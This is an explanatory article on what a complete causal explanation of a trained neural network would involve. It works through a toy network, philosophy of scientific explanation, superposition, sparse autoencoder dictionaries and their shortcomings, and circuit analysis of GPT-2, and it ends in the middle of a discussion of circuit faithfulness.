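# Complete causal explanations of trained neural networks as an ideal for interpretability research

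## What is a complete causal explanation of a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until it performs a task well, such as naming the objects in photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Looking at these numbers does not show how the network performs the task. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. One branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, explains a network's behaviour by its internal causal workings, much as physiology explains a heartbeat by muscles and valves. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) trace this branch to a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues.

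Some researchers think interpretability should aim for a complete causal explanation of a trained network, which would describe the features the network has learned, how they interact, and how training produced them. The first difficulty is defining "complete". Anyone with a copy of a network can already list every number in it and every step of its computation, but this list explains very little even though it leaves nothing out.

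### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A network takes in a list of numbers, which may encode a picture or a sentence, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing every negative total with zero. The multipliers, and some constants that the layers add, are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The totals that the layers compute are activations, which depend on the input.

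A network small enough to write out in full has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two activations between input and output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

With both inputs off, everything is 0. With one input on, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. With both on, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The output is therefore 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise.

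Working through these cases shows what each part of the network does. The first activation counts the inputs that are on. The second rises above zero only when both inputs are on, in which case the last step cancels the count. "How many inputs are on" and "both inputs are on" are features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations. The two activations and their connections form a circuit, a part of a network whose components together carry out an identifiable computation. Here the circuit is the whole network, but in a large model it would be a small fraction.

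Features in real networks seldom correspond neatly to single activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. A researcher who claims that a pattern of activations represents a property therefore needs evidence, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work on language models. First, the activations must carry enough information about the property for a small added classifier to detect it. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the input. If a researcher takes activations from an input that has the property and inserts them while the network processes an input that lacks it, the network should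 become more likely to respond as if the property were there.

Correlation is enough to show that the information is present, but testing the conditions about use and misrepresentation requires intervention, which means changing an internal quantity and observing the effects downstream. Ablation removes a component, and patching replaces its value with one from another input. In the small network, ablating h₂ (setting it to 0) while both inputs are on changes the output from 0 to 2. Patching the value h₂ = 1 into a run with only one input on changes the output from 1 to −1. Such experiments distinguish causes from mere correlates. Blood flow rises while people perform mental tasks, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, but that alone does not mean blood flow explains how people perform those tasks.

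### Knowing every number

Interpretability researchers can observe a trained network without measurement error, repeat any experiment exactly, and intervene at any point to any precision. Almost no other empirical scientists can examine what they study so well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body but still does not understand the organism.

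The missing knowledge is about how a trained network is organised. Engineers specify a network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect, but not what its parts will do. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that components take on specialised roles during training that programmers do not usually anticipate, and that the working parts may not correspond to the neurons and layers of the architecture. Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a written label such as "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not made this mistake foreseeable. A method that highlights the influential part of the picture would point to the label, but would not show why the label outweighed the fruit.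 The mistake became easy to explain and predict after researchers examined CLIP's internals and found neurons that respond to both images and text.

All the weights of CLIP were open to inspection before anyone found those neurons. Someone who knows the weights and the input can at least produce a computational trace, the record of every arithmetic step the network takes on that input. For the small network with both inputs on, the trace is short. The network adds 1 and 1 to get 2, subtracts 1 to get 1, then doubles that 1 and subtracts the result from 2 to get 0. For a network with billions of weights, the trace of a single output can run to billions of steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace a "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that this network, given this input, yields this output.

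The trace is an exact answer to why the network produced this output, and it is causal because each step produces the next. But a reader who checked every line would confirm only that the output follows from the arithmetic, which was never in doubt. They would still not know that the output was determined by a label rather than the apple.

### Four criteria, and why the trace passes them

The trace should not count as a perfect explanation, but it is an explanation of the right kind. It meets all four criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to define mechanistic interpretability.

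An explanation must be *model-level*, which means that it concerns the network and not the software around it. A language model by itself returns probabilities for the next piece of text. A product adds at least a rule for choosing among them, and often tools, hidden prompts and other models. The two authors write, "Though models may think, only systems behave," and accept that a full account of a model can therefore leave an AI agent's behavior partly unexplained.

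The explanation must be *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that are really there. Both activations in the small network depend only on the sum of the inputs, so nothing inside it corresponds to a check for whether x₁ is on and x₂ is off, or for the reverse. An explanation in which the network makes these two checks in turn and outputs 1 if either succeeds is therefore not ontic, even though it gets every output right.

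A complete causal explanation must be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it follows a chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. This excludes bare correlations, explanations by purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood"), and explanations that only cite a general law ("metals expand when heated").

Finally, it must be *falsifiable*, with testable predictions that could turn out wrong.

The trace is about the model, refers to numbers the model really computes, skips no step, and would be refuted by a single arithmetic error, so it is a valid mechanistic explanation. The criteria therefore distinguish mechanistic explanations from other kinds but don't identify which ones are good. To do that, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use explanatory virtues in the companion paper, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. They draw these virtues from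 several traditions in the philosophy of science and then grade the trace on them.

| Virtue | What it asks of an explanation | The trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and precision | Fits the observations and makes definite predictions | Yes |
| Consistency | Contains no contradiction | Yes |
| Co-explanation and unification | Accounts for many observations together | No; it treats every input separately |
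| Simplicity | Posits few entities, or has a short description | No; it does not compress the weights at all |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts things not yet observed | No |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse under any small change | No; a small change to one weight rarely matters |
| Lawfulness | Draws on general principles | No |

They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important, and the trace does badly on each. They stress its lack of simplicity. Simplicity can mean the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description in bits, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. The trace of a large network does badly on any reasonable one. Even for the small network, the trace needs a separate calculation for each of the four possible inputs, while "count the inputs that are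 on, and cancel the count if both are" covers them all.

The low grade for being hard to vary is more debatable. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would improve its accuracy (the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observations) minus its complexity. The reason given for the low grade is that slightly changing a weight usually leaves the network performing as before. But the altered arithmetic no longer produces exactly the recorded output. Whether the trace is easy to vary therefore depends on how closely its result has to match that output, as does whether the trace is complete.

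The methods researchers use also fall short. Clustering simplifies by sorting inputs or activations into groups and treating each member like a typical one, but it gives no causal chain. Sparse autoencoders are second networks, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some of these features may have little effect on what the original network does, and to that extent they are free parameters in the explanation. Circuit analysis does trace causes, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that researchers mostly study circuits one at a time, with few principles about how circuits relate to one another or which ones to expect in a given network. Researchers could therefore collect many accurate circuit descriptions without explaining the network as a whole.

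### The ideal in the philosophy of science

Philosophers encountered the problem of explanations that contain everything long before large networks existed. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, tried to defend the view that scientific explanation rests on laws, even though scientists readily accept explanations that mention no law. For example, the presence of uranium in a nearby rock is a good explanation of why a Geiger counter clicks, though it leaves out the physics of radioactive decay and the workings of the counter.

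Railton's solution was to distinguish the explanations people give from an *ideal explanatory text*. For an event with causes, the ideal text would contain every node and link in the causal network that led to it, describe the mechanisms in full detail, and derive the relevant laws from theory. It would cover all levels of analysis, from fundamental physics upwards. If time had no beginning, or if it is infinitely divisible, the text would be infinitely long. Actual explanations convey parts of it. The remark about uranium carries explanatory information because it reduces a listener's uncertainty about what the text contains. A textbook chapter on alpha decay carries much more of this information.

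Nobody could write such a text, and Railton did not propose that anybody try. The working ideal is to be able, in principle, to produce any part of it, and different specialists may be able to produce different parts. Understanding is incomplete if there are links that nobody could fill in even in principle. Railton conceded a weakness in the account, which is that it relies on a notion of information about a text for which he had no theory. On his definition, even the remark that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long would convey a little explanatory information. He accepted such remarks as explanatory, but only to the lowest degree.

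Under this proposal, the trace is less complete than it looks. Researchers can already produce any part of Railton's text that concerns arithmetic. But the trace leaves out the parts about higher levels, where features and circuits belong, and the parts that follow causes back through training and the data.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, applied the idea to mechanisms. His paper *When mechanistic models explain* places models on a continuum. A *mechanism sketch*, at one end, describes some parts and activities but leaves gaps. Sketches mislead when words such as "encode", "process" or "represent" hide the gaps, because readers can mistake the name of an unknown process for knowledge of it. Interpretability researchers use such words too. For example, "this layer processes grammar" is a sketch until someone shows which activations carry which grammatical properties and what later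 layers do with them.

The *ideally complete description* is at the other end, and includes every entity, activity and feature of organisation that is relevant to any aspect of the phenomenon. Craver presents it as the mechanical counterpart of Railton's text, but adds that it would be useless for prediction and control and "utterly unilluminating to human beings", who cannot keep so many details in mind. He also requires the description to be true of the parts. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the electrical signal of a nerve cell with great success, but they insisted that the equations did not explain the signal because the underlying mechanism was still largely unknown. Craver (2014) generalises the requirement, holding that a representation conveys explanatory information only when it describes the real, ontic explanation of the phenomenon. The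 second of the four criteria for interpretability is based on this idea.

Craver and David Kaplan hold that an explanation is complete when it includes all and only the factors relevant to a stated contrast, that is, to why one thing happened rather than another. Adding relevant details improves an explanation, other things being equal, but adding irrelevant ones does not. They therefore reject critics' reading of the continuum, on which more detail always makes an explanation better, which would be an odd view given how much scientists gain by leaving things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raise a remaining puzzle about how to think of an ideal that people perhaps ought never to realise, because the result would be too unwieldy to use. The best available answer still seems to be Railton's, that an ideal can guide research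 by determining what counts as missing from an explanation, whether or not anyone ever completes it.

David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that understanding an information-processing machine takes three levels of analysis. The computational level describes what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level describes the representations the machine uses and the procedure that transforms them. The implementation level describes how the machine physically carries out that procedure. For the small network, the computational level is checking whether exactly one input is on, the algorithmic level is counting the inputs that are on and cancelling the count if both are, and the implementation level is the multiplications and the hardware that performs them.

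Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Marr's scheme to identify what researchers don't yet understand about networks. Researchers know the implementation level essentially in full, and the trace belongs to that level, but they lack an explanation at the algorithmic level. Such an explanation has to match the network stage by stage, in its internal workings as well as its outputs. The two-checks story about the small network fails because it doesn't match in this way.

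### Three things people call complete

Much of the disagreement about the ideal arises because people use one word for different achievements. One of these is a *full description*, which consists of the network's weights, its architecture and the trace for any input. Anyone who can copy and run a network already has its full description, so interpretability research would have nothing left to do if this were the goal.

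*An explanation that omits no relevant cause* can leave out most of the network's numbers, as long as those it leaves out make no difference to what it explains. It must also say how the remaining factors are organised. Craver and Kaplan's norm is for this kind of completeness, which is also the kind the ideal calls for. Such an explanation may still be long. If ten million features each contribute something to a model's answers, it must cover all ten million.

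People who want to *understand* a network often want an account that one person can grasp. Whether a person can grasp it depends on their concepts and working memory. Such an account can also be quite incomplete. For example, "Neurons that respond to both images and text let a written label override the object" is easy to grasp and very useful, but it leaves out nearly everything about how CLIP recognises an apple.

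For the small network, a full description, an explanation without omissions, and an account that one person can understand are nearly the same thing, so toy examples mislead. In a large model, a full description is trivial to obtain, but an explanation without omissions may be enormous, and an understandable one may have to be a sketch. Whether an explanation can be both complete and understandable depends partly on whether people can learn the concepts that models use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hopeful answer as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

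Under Railton's division of labour, a group of researchers could hold an explanation that omits nothing relevant, even if no member grasped the whole and each could produce only some part on demand. Biologists' knowledge of the cell is divided in roughly this way. Whether such an explanation would satisfy those who want interpretability to make AI systems safe depends on how they plan to use it.

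### Complete for which question, which inputs, and how closely?

"All and only the relevant factors" has no meaning until someone specifies what the factors are relevant to. In the small network, the count in h₁ explains why the output is 1 when one input is on and 0 when neither is, and h₂ plays no part. But explaining why the output falls back to 0 when the second input comes on requires h₂.

The range of inputs matters as much. If the two inputs were never on together, h₂ would always be 0, and a complete explanation over that range would leave it out. If the range instead included fractional inputs, the explanation would have to change. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give an output of 1 although neither is fully on, so "exactly one input is on" no longer describes what the network computes. A better description is that the output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then falls.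 An explanation can therefore be complete for the inputs researchers examined but wrong for unusual ones, which is a practical concern for any model released to the public.

Whether an explanation is complete also depends on how much error is tolerated. Changing the weight from −2 to −1.99 raises the output with both inputs on from 0 to 0.01. An explanation may ignore that difference for someone who only needs to tell 0 from 1, but must cover it for someone who needs the exact output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's koan that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and credit Nora Belrose with adding that one also has to choose the metric in which to measure precision. The metric matters because an explanation might reproduce a language model's average accuracy very closely and still miss the rare answers that matter most.

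An explanation that avoided all these choices would have to account for every output, on every possible input, to the last digit. In a large trained network, nearly every weight alters some output in some decimal place, so nearly every weight would count as relevant. An explanation that omits no relevant cause would then have to contain about as much as the full description. A short organising account might still exist, as it does for the small network, but nothing guarantees one. The ideal therefore needs a stated tolerance if it is to require anything that a copy of the weights does not already supply.

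People's interests determine which question an explanation must answer, but not whether the answer is complete. Kästner and Crook describe a system's opacity as relative to a person's interests and knowledge, and they expect fewer of the system's elements to count as relevant in low-stakes settings. Craver argues that once the question is fixed, whether a given detail is relevant to it is as objective as any other fact. In a network, researchers can often settle this by intervening. A claim to have explained a model completely must therefore specify the behaviour, the range of inputs and the permitted error. Testing such a claim is a separate problem with its own formal methods.

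### The parts of the ideal

Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that researchers who count and categorise the features in a model may resemble a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact with their environment. A complete causal explanation of a network would have to identify its *features*, much as the biologist names species, by stating which properties the network represents and in which activations. It would also have to describe the features' *interactions*, the circuits through which some features cause others and finally the network's answer, because a list of features does not explain how the network produces an output.

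These two parts make up what philosophers, following Wesley Salmon, call a constitutive explanation, which accounts for a system's behaviour by its components and their organisation. Craver's norms in *When mechanistic models explain* apply to constitutive explanations, and most work on circuits aims only for these. Salmon distinguished them from etiological explanations, which describe how something came about. An etiological explanation of a network would describe how the data and the training procedure produced these features and interactions rather than others. A person could know exactly how the small network computes its answer and have no idea why its weights have those values, or whether a second training run would produce the same ones.

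## What would it have to say about the features a network has learned?

A complete inventory of a network's features would list each feature, how the network encodes it in its activations, and the inputs on which it is active. It would also include any part of the activations that the listed features do not account for. For the small two-input network, the inventory takes one line for each of the two activations, and nothing is left over.

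It is hard to say which features a large network has, because the answer depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the inventory would miss a chemical structure that a protein-folding model relied on but no chemist had yet recognised. They tentatively used a third definition, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (a single activation). They admit that this is slightly circular. It also makes one network's inventory depend on what a larger network would do, and that larger network may never exist.

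The definition has to refer to a larger network because real networks rarely have a separate neuron for each feature. Some neurons in image models respond cleanly to one thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues explain this with superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. They treat a layer's activations as an arrow in a space with one dimension per activation, and each feature as a direction. When several features are active, their arrows add up. A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adding the results. If two directions are at right angles, neither feature affects the measurement of the other.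 But a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so any further features must overlap with others.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show what happens. Let A, B and C have directions of length 1, placed 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

| Active features | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
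| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the readings for B and C are each −0.5, although neither is present. This interference is harmless here because a layer that replaces negative totals with zero removes it and recovers A exactly. When A and B are active together, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1, and replacing negative totals with zero cannot correct them. When all three are active, they cancel, leaving the same activations as when none is active.

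The arrangement therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks to compress five features into two activations and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The experiments show that superposition occurs in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the detail carries over to real ones.

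If superposition occurs in real networks, nobody can compile the inventory of features neuron by neuron. In the example, the second activation is 0.87 when B is active and −0.87 when C is, so it responds to two unrelated features. The inventory has to list directions in activation space instead of neurons, and nothing in the weights labels those directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder compiles the list

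Researchers mostly look for these directions with sparse autoencoders. They run the network on a large body of text and record the activations of one layer, which gives a long list x of numbers for each piece of text. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix, adds constants and sets most of the results to zero. What remains is a set of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero for any given input. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a learned direction dᵢ and adds up the results, together with a constant list b. The original activations are then

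x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + error

where the error is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error small while keeping few strengths above zero, either by adding a penalty for active strengths or by keeping only the k largest. Finally a person, or another language model, looks at the texts on which each direction is active and writes a label for it.

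The equation covers everything the inventory must include. The learned directions form a dictionary, whose entries are the candidate features. Each dᵢ specifies how the network encodes a feature, each fᵢ specifies when and how strongly it is active, and the error is what is left over. "Entry" is a safer word than "feature" here because it leaves open whether the network itself uses that direction.

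Even a dictionary with exactly the right features can leave an error. Suppose a dictionary for the three-feature example contained only A, B and C, and its encoder took the readings in the table and set negative ones to zero. With A and B both active, the encoder would give each a strength of 0.5. The dictionary would then reconstruct the activations at half their size, and the other half would be the error.

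### What the dictionary leaves over

The equation holds for any dictionary, even one of random directions, because the error is defined as the remainder. A dictionary is a complete inventory, to a stated tolerance, only if the error contains nothing the network relies on. Researchers measure the error's size by the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary explains. They measure its importance by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and observing how much worse the network predicts the next piece of text. They usually quantify this by the increase in the network's loss, which is lower for better predictions.

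Researchers often convert the rise in loss into a score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_dictionary) / (L₀ − L_original)

where L₀ is the loss after setting the layer's activations to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm. The trouble is that zeroing a whole layer wrecks a language model, which makes almost anything look good in comparison. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page about one dictionary for Google's model Gemma 2 2B, lists a loss of 2.94 for the original model, 3.05 with the dictionary and 12.44 with the layer zeroed. The score is 0.99, although the dictionary explains only 75% of the variance. The rise of 0.11 means that the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) roughly 10% less probability on average.

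In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a more informative comparison, with models trained using less computing power. Their dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on the usual measure, but with the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. By that standard, the missing 1.8% included much of what GPT-4 learned in the last nine tenths of its training.

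Variance explained can mislead just as badly. In many language models, a few activations take enormous values, which can put almost all of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction held about 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. Their dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they compared, standard dictionaries with 64 active entries missed 12% to 33% of that variance.

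A larger dictionary reduces the error but may never remove it. Gao and colleagues' measurements fitted a curve that levels off above zero much better than one that falls to zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) could predict about half of the error by multiplying the original activations by one fixed matrix. This half shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably includes features that larger dictionaries would find. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the unpredictable half stayed roughly constant over a wide range of dictionary sizes, as long as the number of active entries was fixed, and a new autoencoder trained on it found entries that were less interpretable. The unpredictable half also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so it is hard to dismiss as meaningless noise.

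### The list depends on the tool

Different dictionaries give different lists of features, so even a dictionary with no error would not settle which features exist. One reason the lists differ is feature splitting, in which a broad entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. In an early example, an entry for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as characters, split into three entries in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

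If splitting only added finer detail, the largest dictionary would be the best one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dictionaries approach a canonical list, which it defines as unique, complete and atomic (made of units that do not break down further).

One test of completeness transferred entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones for the language model GPT-2. If adding an entry improved the reconstruction, it carried information missing from the smaller dictionary. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already contained the same information, which was now counted twice. The larger dictionaries had entries of both kinds. Of 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size.

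To test whether the entries in a dictionary of 49,152 were atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the entries' directions, and it broke many of them into parts. An entry for Albert Einstein became a combination of scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance of the original directions, so the Einstein entry may contain information that its parts leave out.

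Sparsity plausibly explains such compound entries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. Training rewards fewer active entries, so a large enough autoencoder will tend to learn "blue square" whether or not the network represents blue squares as a distinct feature. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields the canonical list of features, and are unsure whether such a list exists.

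The entries an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting values as well as its size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting values. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry pointing in nearly the same direction. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training shrank the second group at first, but it levelled off at around 8% of entries.

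Together, the unstable entries covered nearly the same region of the space in every run, even though their individual directions changed. The autoencoders seem to have been using different axes to describe the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. The autoencoders reliably recovered 80 features that were spread throughout a 32-dimensional space. They recovered another 20, packed into a single plane, much less well, and the entries for these reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This suggests that an inventory could sometimes identify a region with confidence but not the features inside it. Identifying the shared region in GPT-2 would still leave much unspecified, because its effective dimension was around 60% of that of the whole space.

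In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, the unstable entries were mostly unimportant. Deleting four times as many unstable entries as stable ones did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions. Delisle and Tan, however, found that on average 47 of the 50 entries whose removal did most damage to GPT-2 failed to reappear in another run. The two findings are compatible because Delisle and Tan found the problem at the very top of the ranking, in the roughly 1% of entries that jointly reconstruct the dominant direction. A random sample would contain few of these. But researchers often choose the top-ranked entries to study, so they may be studying products of the autoencoder's starting point.

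### Features that are not single directions

Dictionaries have trouble with several features packed into one plane, and some single features may need two or more dimensions. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Leask and colleagues describe a cluster of dictionary entries in GPT-2 whose combined output forms a cycle for the names of weekdays.

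Suppose a network stores the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. It could then compute the day three days after Friday by rotating Friday's point three steps around the circle. A dictionary might contain one entry for each day, with the right entry active every time and hardly any error, but it would still leave out the order of the days, which the calculation depends on. A complete inventory would have to describe the plane containing the circle, the circle itself, and each day's position on it.

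Circles fit inside a flat region, so methods that look for directions can at least find the region. Other shapes may be harder to find. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) mentions a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that represents the probability of each next token with a fractal. The paper adds that it is unclear whether large language models do anything similar. There has since been more evidence of complicated geometry in language models, including *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a study of a counting task listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect that directions will still be common. Layers mostly multiply and add, so a layer can pick out a direction in one step but usually needs several to decode more complicated shapes.

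### Could anyone know that the list was exhaustive?

Even zero reconstruction error would not show that a dictionary explains the network. As Gao and colleagues point out, a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate entry for each one, which would repeat the full description without explaining anything. Plausible labels don't guarantee an explanation either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the entries could still score well on automatic tests of whether their labels fit. Checking whether entries reappeared across runs worked better, because hardly any of these did.

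Rare features are a further problem. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their dictionaries. Dictionaries may also be much too small. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly say that Anthropic trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and worry that it will ultimately need billions.

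An inventory can also contain a feature and be wrong about when it is active. In absorption, a specific entry activates in place of a general one on some inputs. An entry for words beginning with E might fail to activate on "Einstein" because the Einstein entry already covers it. Someone who relied on the general entry would wrongly conclude that the feature was absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists absorption among known failures, along with duplicate entries and entries that are never active.

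Researchers could show at most that a list of features is exhaustive for particular inputs and a particular error tolerance, by deleting everything not on the list and finding that the network's behavior barely changes. That would be a substantial achievement, but it would not show that the features listed are the right units, since a list with "blue square" and one with "blue" and "square" could both pass this test.

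Many researchers blame these faults on present dictionaries rather than on the ideal, and have fixed some of them. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards. In the models that the direction had affected, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important entries then reappeared in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and built dictionaries that explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, some with a million entries, use a training method known to reduce absorption. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) lets the number of active entries vary with the complexity of the input, and reports smaller errors and less harm to GPT-2's predictions than earlier designs.

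The leftover error has been harder to reduce than the instability. Delisle and Tan's correction cut the error outside the dominant direction by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but left more than a fifth of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In the other models they tested, it cut the error by less than 5%. Adding more entries does not always help either. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for the outputs of attention layers, which move information between words. With the same number of active entries, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently.

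Others would look for units in the weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts that do separate jobs. The weights are the same for every input, so this approach does not start from a catalogue of activations. Olah and colleagues doubt that it avoids superposition, because features that share dimensions can also share weights. If two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and the network has to double both, a single weight does both jobs. Counting that weight as one unit would merge two features that the inventory should list separately.

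A more modest reply is to give up on a single list of features. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, to be revised if a circuit or a region of the space turns out to be more stable than the individual features. That seems right while dictionaries disagree, but the inventory would then have to record which tool produced it and which entries still appear when the tool changes. It would still be an open question whether the rival lists are equally good explanations.

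## What would it have to say about how the features interact?

Two networks can have the same features and compute different things. In the small network with two inputs, h₁ is the number of inputs that are on, h₂ is above zero only when both are on, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. Changing the −2 to −1 doesn't affect either feature, but with both inputs on, the output becomes 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. The altered network therefore computes whether at least one input is on, rather than whether exactly one is.

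Explaining either network also requires knowing which features affect which others, in what direction, how strongly and under what conditions. In a large model, this list could be far longer than the inventory of features. A set of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million features make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and checking one pair per second would take almost 16,000 years. Some effects also depend on three or more features at once. Most pairs presumably have no interaction worth mentioning, so the task is to find the ones that do and show that nothing important is missing.

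### A circuit for choosing a name

Early work kept the problem manageable by tracing interactions between larger components on a single task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that isn't repeated. The model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. On average, the correct name's logit, the raw score that the model converts to a probability, is 3.56 higher. A difference of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

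The components were attention heads, which copy information from one token's activations into another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a restricted form of patching. They replaced what a head sent to one destination with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the correct name's lead shrank.

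The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads copy this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the *name movers* attend less to John. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Eight backup heads also copy that name, mostly when the name movers are removed. Two other heads make the right name less likely, possibly because hedging reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. The circuit doesn't include the MLP layers, which process each token separately, although the model fails at the task if all of them after the first are removed.

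### Faithful but incomplete

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, setting each to its average value over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit is *faithful* if it gives the right name nearly the same average lead as the whole model does. The model's average lead was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 smaller, or 87% of the model's.

A circuit can pass this test while omitting half of the mechanism. Suppose two heads, A and B, do the same job, and the right name leads by 3 whenever at least one of them works. A circuit containing only A also gives a lead of 3, so it is perfectly faithful even though it omits B, which the model uses just as much.

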